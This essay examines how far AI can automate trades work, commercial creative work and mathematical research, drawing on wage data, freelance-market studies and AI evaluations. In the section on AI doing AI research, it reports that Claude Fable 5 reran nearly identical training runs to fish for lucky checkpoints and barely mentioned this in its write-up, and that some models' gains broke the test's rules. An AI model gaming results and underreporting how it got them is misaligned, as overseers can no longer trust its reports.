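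None of this does much for the old house with the damp wall. American builders started about 1.36 million homes last year, according to Realtor.com figures cited in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The country has roughly 145 million homes, so replacing them all at that rate would take more than a century. Designing buildings for machines could therefore reduce installation work decades before it had much effect on repair. Owners replace kitchens and boilers more often than houses, which would bring standard parts into old buildings sooner, but those parts would still have to connect to whatever is already in the wall.

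### Jobs and pay

The table combines the figures for electricians with those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*. The plumbers' 2025 pay comes from WageDex's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters Salary*, which republishes official data.

| | Electricians | Plumbers and pipefitters |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 821,000 (2025) | 504,500 (2024) |
| Median annual pay, May 2025 | $63,190 | $63,800 |
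| Rise in median pay since May 2024 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Projected growth in jobs | 9% (2025–35) | 4% (2024–34) |
| Projected openings each year | 72,700 | 44,000 |

New jobs account for only about a tenth of the openings for electricians and a twentieth of those for plumbers. The rest arise because people retire or move to other work.

Median pay for all US workers rose 3 percent over the same year, more than twice as fast as in either trade. New apprentices, who earn less than trained workers, may have pulled the trades' medians down. Even so, the typical electrician's pay had not yet risen as much by May 2025 as talk of a shortage would suggest.

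### The data-centre boom

Some electricians are doing much better because technology companies are rushing to build data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Electrical work makes up 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building one, according to union figures in the Bricks & Bytes Bulletin, a construction newsletter. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) reported plenty of work and overtime for union members. In Abilene, Texas, a local electrician told Chinese state television that one firm had lost 42 electricians in a day. The electrician also said data-centre jobs paid three times what local subcontractors offered. *高薪抢工，美国数据中心建设告急* (金融时报, 2026) repeated that figure but noted that it was a personal estimate.

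Resistance to automation keeps these jobs in existence, but a comparison within the trade suggests that these wages also depend on how badly customers need to hire. Osmonbekov reports a KPMG analysis which found that pay at non-residential electrical contractors rose 6.7 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while pay at residential contractors rose 2.6 percent. The gap was the widest since at least 2000. Wiring in houses is no easier to automate than wiring in data centres, and repairs in old houses are probably harder. Yet the pay of residential electricians grew more slowly than the national average of about 4 percent a year.

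The number of jobs followed the same pattern. Contractors who work on houses lost 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those who work on data centres, factories and offices added 80,600. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, told Osmonbekov that high mortgage rates and house prices had mostly caused the slump in homebuilding, so data centres did not take all those workers away.

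The boom is also narrow. Total construction spending in June was 3.2 percent lower than a year earlier, the eleventh year-on-year fall in a row, according to KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026). Contractor's *Power, Tariffs and Labor are Reshaping the Nonresidential Construction Market* reported that spending on building factories had fallen about 22 percent. The boom may not last, either. A typical data centre employs 1,600 to 1,700 people during construction, and most of them have to find another project when it is finished, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. In its report on July's spending, KPMG (2026) said the risk to the build-out was greater in 2028 and beyond, citing slow grid connections, energy costs and local opposition.

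A data centre is also a new building with long runs of similar equipment, so it suits drilling robots and factory-made modules much better than an old house does. The best-paid electrical work may therefore be easier to automate than lower-paid work.

### Would newcomers lower the pay?

If office workers lose their jobs to AI and retrain as electricians, the extra supply could hold down electricians' wages. Some of the largest buyers of this labour are already paying to train more workers. 金融时报 reports that Meta plans to spend $115 million this year on training electricians, welders, plumbers and other technicians, and that Google has committed $50 million. A company that wants its buildings finished sooner gains from having more electricians to choose from, though it may not be trying to lower wages.

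Defenders of the trades reply that nobody can enter them quickly. Electricians and plumbers usually train for four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work each year, and most states require a licence. States and localities often require plumbers to have two to five years of experience and pass an exam before working alone. About a fifth of American electricians are over 55, so retirements create vacancies but also leave fewer people to train apprentices.

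These rules slow an influx of workers but don't stop it. The electricians' union branch in Northern Virginia, a hub of the data-centre industry, doubled its membership to 14,700 in seven years, according to the Bricks & Bytes Bulletin. Apprentices also do useful work long before they qualify, so some of the extra labour is available in the first year. The delay may hurt the newcomers. Someone drawn by today's wages to start an apprenticeship in 2027 will finish in 2031 or 2032, possibly after the boom has ended.

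Pay does not always closely follow the number of workers, either. KPMG found that when immigration enforcement shrank the construction workforce between 2008 and 2013, the affected counties built fewer homes and new-home prices rose 12 to 17 percent within three years, but construction wages did not rise. Builders who cannot find one kind of worker may cancel a project that would also have employed several other kinds. Conversely, an influx of electricians could allow some delayed projects to go ahead, which would offset part of the downward pressure on pay.

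Licences protect workers from competition even when machines or novices could do the work. If AI guidance made beginners reliable, contractors would have a strong case for shorter apprenticeships, or for letting one licensed plumber sign off the work of many unlicensed assistants. Experienced plumbers would then depend on state legislatures to protect their pay, even though robots still couldn't do the repairs.

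## Writing, illustration and music made for sale

Illustrations, advertisements and recorded music can reach the buyer as computer files, so a machine that produces them does not need hands or the ability to work in cramped spaces. Frey and Osborne's argument that creative values are too hard to program is also weaker now that models can learn from examples, so people who still expect creative work to resist automation need other reasons.

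Their case has four premises: creative work is valuable because it departs from the average, while AI models reproduce what is common; no automatic test can separate good work from bad; someone has to decide what to make; and audiences care that a person made it. Each premise could be true without the others, and even a true one might protect very few jobs.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a typical small commission. Skyline Tree Services wanted a flat, two-dimensional animated advertisement of about 60 seconds and supplied only a recorded voiceover. The animator had to choose what to show at each moment, make the company look trustworthy and decide when the video was good enough to send. These tasks take creative judgement, but a client like this mainly wants to attract customers and doesn't need exceptional art.

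### Can models write anything but average prose?

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and usually picking a likely one, so its prose tends to resemble much other prose. The novelist Vauhini Vara described ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", and said that great characters and plots are not like that.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether models could do better. Graduates of leading US writing programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated members of the public compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

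At first the models worked only from instructions and sample passages. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on one author's complete works at a time. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The percentages for fine-tuned models are the paper's own estimates, and those for prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
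|---|---|---|
| Prompted models: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned models: better written | 58% | 70% |

The trained writers clearly preferred human work to the prompted models' writing, but they preferred the models' writing after the models were fine-tuned on the author's books. This was partly because fine-tuning removed features that had put them off, such as frequent clichés. General readers already preferred the prompted models' writing.

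A model fine-tuned on Han Kang's prose still produces an average, but it is the average of her writing, which is very unlike most prose. A model can therefore learn a distinctive style from examples. This did not require an especially large body of work, since the models did about as well for authors who had written less.

However, the skilled writers and the models both imitated the styles of other authors, who took no part, so the experiment does not compare AI with the most original writers. It also used short passages, and Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that the models of the time could not keep a plot coherent over thousands of words. Those models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old, so both that limit and the trained writers' poor opinion of prompted AI may be out of date.

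General readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.08 and 0.26, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the trained writers. A publisher selling to the public therefore does not have to satisfy one shared standard of quality, which makes it easier to sell writing that experts would reject.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3 percent of what the trained writers would charge for a manuscript of that length, which implies a human price of roughly $27,000. The $81 covers only raw text, which somebody would still have to turn into a novel. But a publisher could pay an editor for several months to do that and still spend less than it would on a manuscript from a trained writer.

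### Does AI make everything sound alike?

AI suggestions can improve individual stories while making them more alike. If a thousand writers ask the same model for a plot about a lighthouse keeper, many will get similar suggestions. Each suggestion may be better than the writer's own idea, and only someone who reads many of the stories will notice the repetition. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research which found that relying on AI reduced the collective diversity of new writing.

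Much paid writing has to stand out from other writing, and AI can make that harder. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) reviews research on two examples from hiring. AI drafts made job advertisements more generic and less informative. An AI tool for cover letters helped applicants tailor each letter to the job, but tailoring then became a weaker predictor of callbacks. An advertiser could likewise gain less from a better advertisement if every competitor's advertisement improved at the same time.

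The fiction experiment suggests that the sameness may come from how people use the models. The detection program Pangram identified 97 percent of the prompted passages as AI writing, even though they were supposed to sound like dozens of different authors. It identified only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The prompted passages evidently shared a recognisable style, which training on particular authors largely removed.

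Detection measures variety only indirectly, because passages can escape a detector and still share plots or images. Fine-tuning on existing authors also preserves the variety in their work without adding to it, and publishers would have an incentive to train models on the same few best-sellers. Sameness is a good reason for a culture to want human writers, but it gives an individual client much less reason to hire one, because the client sees and pays for a single finished piece.

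### Telling good work from bad

A chess program can learn from the result of each game, but a computer has no such simple way to score an animated advertisement. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, faced this problem when building a test of whether AI could complete whole freelance projects. They tried detailed checklists but found them inadequate, especially for design, because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

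The index uses human judges instead. Each of its 240 projects includes the client's brief, any files needed for the work and the version that a professional produced. A judge compares the AI's version with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of AI versions that pass. The projects include graphic design, animation, audio and 3D modelling, but also architecture, data analysis and web applications, so the rate covers more than creative work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

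Judges agreed with each other more than 94 percent of the time, but chance alone would have produced high agreement, because even the best AI agent passed only 2.5 percent of the projects when the index appeared. Two judges who each rejected 97.5 percent of the work at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. High agreement will be better evidence of reliable judging now that more of the work is good.

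The rate has risen very quickly.

| When | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest results, in which the next-best models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, succeed on about 21 percent of projects. The best model still fails on most projects, but a year earlier one could reasonably have said that AI failed on practically all of them.

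In the examples from mid-2026, newer models produced smoother animation for the tree-care advertisement, and it followed the voiceover better. Another client wanted a model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked good at first, but the judges noticed that its prongs were crude and rounded. A third client wanted a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of it, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a rough, untextured mass. None of Fable 5's attempts at the three projects was good enough for a client to accept.

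The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent that opened both versions and compared them. The researchers adjusted the agent until its overall pass rate matched human judgements of older models. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for human judges, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 percent. As the models improved, the agent came to pass more of their work than people did.

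This only partly supports the premise that no automatic test can determine what is good. The automatic judge failed partly because it could not use the professional software well enough to inspect the files, which is more a lack of computer skill than of taste. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, though it set the pass mark too low. The AI agents also did better work when a second agent criticised their drafts as a demanding client would, so a critic can help improve a piece even if it misjudges when the piece is finished.

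Companies can also collect human choices without asking anybody to explain them. Each time a reader prefers one passage to another, the choice becomes an example a model could learn from. Both the number of choices and the judgment of the people making them limit this method, as the disagreement between trained writers and the public shows.

Cost also limits automation. The researchers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. At a 15.8 percent success rate, each acceptable result could cost about $950, compared with the professionals' average charge of $633. A 41.3 percent success rate would lower that to about $360 at the same cost per attempt. A client would also have to examine the failures, which takes time and the ability to recognize poor work.

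When AI output needs finishing, a designer still has work to do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that staff at Epoch AI regularly do, including graphic design, and judged them by the standards expected of employees. The best models met about 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested two newer models the next month, and neither met the employee standard.

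### Deciding what to make

The instructions specified the content in the fiction experiment, and the client's brief specified it in the Remote Labor Index. In both tests, people therefore decided what was worth making, as researchers do when they pick a problem. An AI model can also make much of this choice. When Fable 5.2 launched, Mollick (2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*) asked it to create "the most impressive thing I can share with people". It made a video with a twist ending on its first attempt, and he thought the video was at the level of a human expert.

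This was a single request with one judge. Despite his open-ended wording, Mollick specified the audience and said the piece should grab them quickly and show the model's range. But a client's brief to a human artist often says no more than that, and the artist is paid to fill in the rest.

Mollick only had to want something and decide whether he had got it. Someone will always have to do that, at least while people are the customers, but this does not necessarily protect creative jobs, because the client can do it. The owner of a tree-care company does not need a professional's help to want more customers, and may be content to pick one of five videos.

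Generating more versions costs almost nothing. Ravindran and colleagues estimate from price lists that a human designer in India charges roughly 150 to 3,000 rupees for a single image, while a standard image from Adobe's Firefly costs about half a rupee, though they call these estimates weak. Indian designers charge about 300 to 2,000 rupees an hour, so paying one for ten minutes to choose among the results would cost 50 to 330 rupees, at least a hundred times as much as making an image. Professional taste therefore becomes the most valuable part of the job, and also the part that clients trying to save money have the strongest reason to skip.

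Clients can safely save money by using automation instead of a professional only when they can spot the mistakes themselves. Most people can tell that a logo is ugly, but a homeowner might be delighted with a generated picture of a bathroom and discover the problem only when a builder asks for the measurements. Professional judgement is worth most where mistakes are expensive and hard for the buyer to spot.

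People who keep their jobs may enjoy them less. An illustrator who used to draw all day, for example, might instead spend it discussing AI drafts with clients, and lose much of the reason for choosing the job. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers about 171 tasks they knew well, mostly done on a computer. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with relationships and dealing with people in person. "Exposed" here means that AI could plausibly do the task or speed it up a lot, so the survey doesn't show that anyone has lost the pleasant tasks yet.

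### Do buyers want a human maker?

Blind comparisons cannot show whether buyers care if a person made the work, because they hide who made it. A reader might prefer the AI passage in a blind test and still refuse to buy a novel written by AI. The clearest test would label identical pieces as human-made or AI-made and compare what people paid for them.

Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported data from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, showing that managers had more confidence in people, whether working alone or with AI, than in AI alone, and that the gap was growing. Since the managers also trusted people who used AI, they may have cared less about whether a person made the work than about having someone to check it and answer for it. If so, the preference could fade as the models become more reliable.

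A buyer who does care about human origin has to be able to verify it. Pangram missed 97 percent of the fine-tuned passages and GPTZero, another detector, missed all of them, so anyone could sell such writing as human work at a human price. The premium is therefore safest where the buyer can see the maker or already knows the maker's reputation. People at a concert can watch the violinist, but violinists on advertising soundtracks were anonymous long before AI, so few viewers will miss them.

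### What happened to freelancers

Freelance marketplaces show automation's effect on paid work early, because clients can stop commissioning without dismissing anyone. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* describes research on 92,547 freelancers on Upwork. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of writing jobs fell by 2 percent and monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent, with the most experienced writers losing the most.

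Research on new job listings found larger falls. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that listings for copywriters fell by more than 30 percent and the arrival of image generators reduced demand for graphic designers and 3D modellers by 17 percent. These results come from 1.4 million listings between July 2021 and July 2023. Jobs and earnings may have fallen less partly because clients cut back on new listings but kept hiring writers they already knew.

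*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) summarises another study, in which demand for freelance skills that AI could replace, including writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below its earlier trend. Demand fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for other skills held up or grew, so a general slump in freelancing does not fully explain the fall. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* also describes fewer jobs in copywriting and translation and rising demand elsewhere.

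Upwork gives a more optimistic account. Its *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* says that AI is replacing only the lowest-value, most transactional jobs in writing and translation, and one of its hiring reports found that demand for content writing had grown 15 percent. In July, Upwork (2026) announced that AI was raising the premium on work that depends on judgement while putting pressure on work that only involves following instructions. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, and OpenAI sells AI, so both have reason to stress the gains, although the gains may be real for freelancers who can do the new work.

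Siddiq and Zhang studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts between 2021 and March 2026 and found that clients in the fields most exposed to AI had become less attentive to who is good. This is the opposite of what we would expect if judgement were commanding a growing premium. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each of 49,610 freelancers would win, based on price, self-description, credentials and reputation. They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction, and how that changed after ChatGPT appeared.

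In the most exposed fields, information about skill became about 7.8 percent less important than in fields with no exposure, while price became about 1.1 percent more important. Freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage, and work moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditisation, because clients seem increasingly to treat freelancers' work as interchangeable.

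The shifts are modest, but they were largest near the end of the period, so they may not be over. The data cover accounting and programming as well as creative work, and leave out people who had closed their accounts, who may have fared worst. A profile is an imperfect guide to taste, but it includes ratings and comments from earlier clients, which should have become more valuable if clients were using AI for drafting and hiring people for their judgement. How AI is used may also matter. Using US payroll data, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) found that employment trends followed the use of AI to automate work but not its use to assist workers.

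### Ordinary commissions and celebrated work

The four premises describe celebrated work quite well. People read Han Kang because nobody else writes like her, critics argue about whether a new book is good, she decides what it will be about, and readers want it to be hers. None of this is true of the tree-care advertisement. A conventional video will do, it only has to satisfy the client, the brief specifies most of what to make, and viewers won't ask who animated it. The premises can all be true without protecting ordinary commissions from automation.

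Many creative workers depend on ordinary commissions. The 358 freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited for the Remote Labor Index had each completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork and earned an average of $23,364 from them, or about $260 a job. Some of these freelancers were engineers or analysts, but illustrators and composers are also familiar with doing many small jobs for clients who want something usable.

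Celebrated work could not easily employ everyone who lost such jobs. Chakrabarty and colleagues put US sales of adult fiction and non-fiction at $6.14 billion in 2024. If authors received a tenth of that and shared it equally, about 10,000 people would get $60,000 each. In practice, a few writers take much of the money, because a successful book can be copied for every reader who wants it. Cheaper production could bring many more books to market, but readers would not have more time to read them.

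More clients might commission creative work if AI made it cheaper. A small company that could never afford an animated advertisement might now pay a designer $50 to make one with AI. To earn as much as before, a designer who used to charge $250 would need five such clients for each old one. Those clients would also have to keep paying a designer even though they could use the same AI themselves.

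Beginners stand to lose the most when small jobs disappear, because these jobs give them paid practice with undemanding clients. After ChatGPT's release, demand for novice freelancers fell even in some fields where AI was creating work. The shift towards cheaper freelancers doesn't necessarily help beginners, because the cheapest person on an international marketplace is often an experienced one in a country with low wages.

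Writers of literary fiction already have another way to learn, in university writing programs. Of the 20 young writers whom *The New Yorker* picked in 2010 as central to their generation, 17 had a master's degree in creative writing. Illustrators and composers could also train mainly in universities, or by publishing their own work and seeing how people respond. But the tree-care company used to pay for some of a young animator's practice, and either way the animator would now have to pay for it.

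## Mathematical research

The validity of a mathematical proof, unlike the quality of an advertisement, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In 2003 Autor and colleagues put forming and testing hypotheses first among the tasks that computers would complement rather than take over. That prediction has failed most visibly in mathematics.

In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then arguably the most important open problem in mathematics. In February, after mathematicians had given AI ten research problems, Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* had concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". In May, Howlett (2026), in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*, had written that hardly anyone was attempting the Riemann hypothesis.

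### From choosing a problem to explaining the answer

Mathematicians prove theorems, but they also choose problems, make conjectures (unproved statements that somebody believes), check one another's arguments and explain them. They can judge some of this work much sooner than the rest.

| Task | Example | How people find out whether it went well |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Deciding to study how prime numbers are spaced | The work leads somewhere or it doesn't, often after years |
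| Conjecturing | Guessing where a certain function equals zero | Somebody finds a proof or a counterexample, sometimes after a century |
| Proving | Finding an argument that covers every case | Somebody checks the argument |
| Checking | Going through the argument line by line | A computer can confirm the result, if somebody writes the proof as code |
| Explaining | Giving an account that others can use | Readers understand it and build on it |

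Autor's phrase "developing a hypothesis" fits the first two rows best. But the rows overlap, because proving a hard theorem also involves a long series of guesses about which smaller results might help.

### Why proofs suit machines

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. It rejects the proof if even one step in a million does not follow. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far more stringent test than asking another AI model whether an argument looks convincing.

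Developers can use that verdict to train a model. It attempts many problems, and they adjust it to make the kinds of steps that led to accepted proofs more likely. Nobody has to mark the attempts, so the model can make far more of them than any teacher could read.

A proof checker's verdict can also guide the search for a proof of one particular theorem. *All digests*, a collection of research summaries, describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model drafts proofs, the proof checker Lean tests them, and the system improves the drafts over thousands of rounds. It solved nine open problems, two of them 56 years old, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A system that fails 9,999 times in 10,000 can still prove a theorem because the checker picks out the one attempt that works, whereas a cleaning robot cannot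 risk repeated failures with a customer's wine glasses.

Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement as it was entered. If a user means to state that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to require that the two numbers be prime, Lean will accept a trivial proof of the weaker statement. People therefore still have to check that the statement in the code matches the theorem they meant, though this usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

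### What AI proved in 2026

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. Asia Times described a "steady drumbeat" of AI results since then. In July an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem dating from 1939. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reported that others had verified the counterexample by the next morning.

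On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the collection. OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

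The estimated cost of computing is very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress, which is less than a mathematician's salary for a few months.

Only 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The model wrote the rest in ordinary mathematical prose, so its ability extended beyond problems that somebody had already set up for a checker. Practice on checkable problems may have taught it to reason well without a checker.

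The most important paper concerned the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where a number called the real part is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they all lie on the line down the middle, where the real part is 1/2. Until October nobody had proved that any band of fixed width within the strip was free of zeros. OpenAI's model proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" in 199 pages, showing that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

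As a result, the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly *x*^(1/2). For primes below 10^24, the limit would fall from about 10^21 to about 10^12. But Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker one.

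Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies that the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, holds in every dimension. People had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to October 18 and the Lean version to the following day. Translating a difficult proof into Lean used to take teams of people months or years.

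On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written. Reading it at one line a second for 40 hours a week would take more than two years. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

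### Counterexamples, old tricks and new ideas

Counterexamples do not seem to account for most of AI's success in mathematical research. They might have suited AI better than general proofs because a computer can search for a single object that breaks a rule, and people can check that object quickly, whereas a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases. But *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that among the 300 open problems that papers mention most, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. OpenAI's October release had a similar share, 21 percent.

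The same analysis found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had been solved in the six months to early December, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The proportion is probably lower among obscure problems because AI companies seek out famous ones, although people had also sought out the famous ones, often for decades.

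A better objection is that the models recombine existing ideas. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the quasi-Riemann proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and the proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. The trick appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart".

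But much human mathematics is recombination too. Sauer began with the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they apply again and again. Recognizing where an old trick might work is a good example of the tacit skill Polanyi described, and here a machine found uses for a trick that the trick's owner had missed. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

Some of the proofs also avoid an obstacle that had stopped people. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can determine, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a whole-number solution. They could not settle the same question for fractions because that seemed to require a special kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, and nobody could find one. OpenAI's model settled it in 62 pages without such a formula. Choosing a less obvious approach takes judgement, even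 if somebody else chose the problem.

### Who decides which questions to ask

djbinder's count covers open problems that somebody has already posed, so it gives little evidence of how well AI can come up with new questions. In summer 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's model was not "posing interesting new conjectures" or building new branches of mathematics, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

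A mathematician choosing a problem has to judge whether it matters and whether they have a chance of solving it. The second judgement is vital for a person, who may lose years to a bad choice, which is why so few people were working on the Riemann hypothesis in May. It is much less important for a company that can try 4,000 problems and fail at more than 3,600 of them. The ability to attempt so many problems has made this part of a mathematician's taste less valuable without machines having to acquire it.

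Language models are also beginning to be used to judge which problems are important. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compared 1,273 candidate problems two at a time, and a statistical model turned the comparisons into a ranking. ProofAtlas says the ranking is not an expert consensus. Nobody has shown that it is good, and any flaws would be hard to demonstrate because mathematicians also disagree about importance.

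Scientists already ask AI what to work on. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction, but when developing a specific question they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. The sample included only scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, and their messages do not show which proposals they followed.

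### Can AI do AI research?

Experiments on AI research can examine judgement more closely, because they can require a model to find its own idea and then measure how well the idea works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours on the specialised chips used for training and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

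Judged generously, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. Epoch credited it with 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training and excluding improvements that broke the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 found no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its final write-up.

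Some of the models' trouble in these results was in carrying out ideas rather than in judgement. The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither matched its score. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the paper's method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. A researcher who chose the right idea would also fail the test if they could not get it to run properly.

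The comparison also put the machines at a disadvantage, because Epoch chose a human method that had succeeded and did not give a group of human researchers the same budget and starting point. Many of those researchers would presumably have failed too, though fewer of them would have hidden the failure.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used two unpublished research questions, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and the original authors knew their own findings when they judged the agents' work. However, the study covers open-ended research, which most tests omit. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that such tests usually set narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, where one would expect AI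 to do best.

In everyday research, people still decide which tasks to give AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't measure the share of all research that agents can do. If researchers began delegating harder tasks between March and October, the increase understates how much the agents improved.

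*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, but some engineering has also turned out to be hard to automate.

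### A lasting advantage or a slow lesson?

People may have a lasting advantage in research judgement. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in promoting automation, wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The AI newsletter *Import AI* expects huge improvements in engineering but sees little evidence of AI contributing the big insights that change a field, partly because such insights are so rare. Their rarity also leaves few examples to learn from.

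Alternatively, judgement may be an ordinary skill that takes a long time to learn because the results come in slowly. A doctoral student may complete only three or four projects before having to choose problems alone, and relies heavily on an adviser's opinions. Developers could give a model faster feedback by training it on everything published before 2000, asking it which questions deserved attention, and scoring its answers against the next 25 years of research. The score would reward fashionable questions as well as important ones, as human careers do.

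Faster proofs also make it quicker to learn which kinds of conjectures tend to be true. The unit distance conjecture took 80 years to settle. If a model can settle many such conjectures in hours, another model can make thousands of them and learn from the results. It would still need a way to tell which true statements are interesting, since most are not. A reasonable start would be to count how many other proofs use a statement, which a computer can do.

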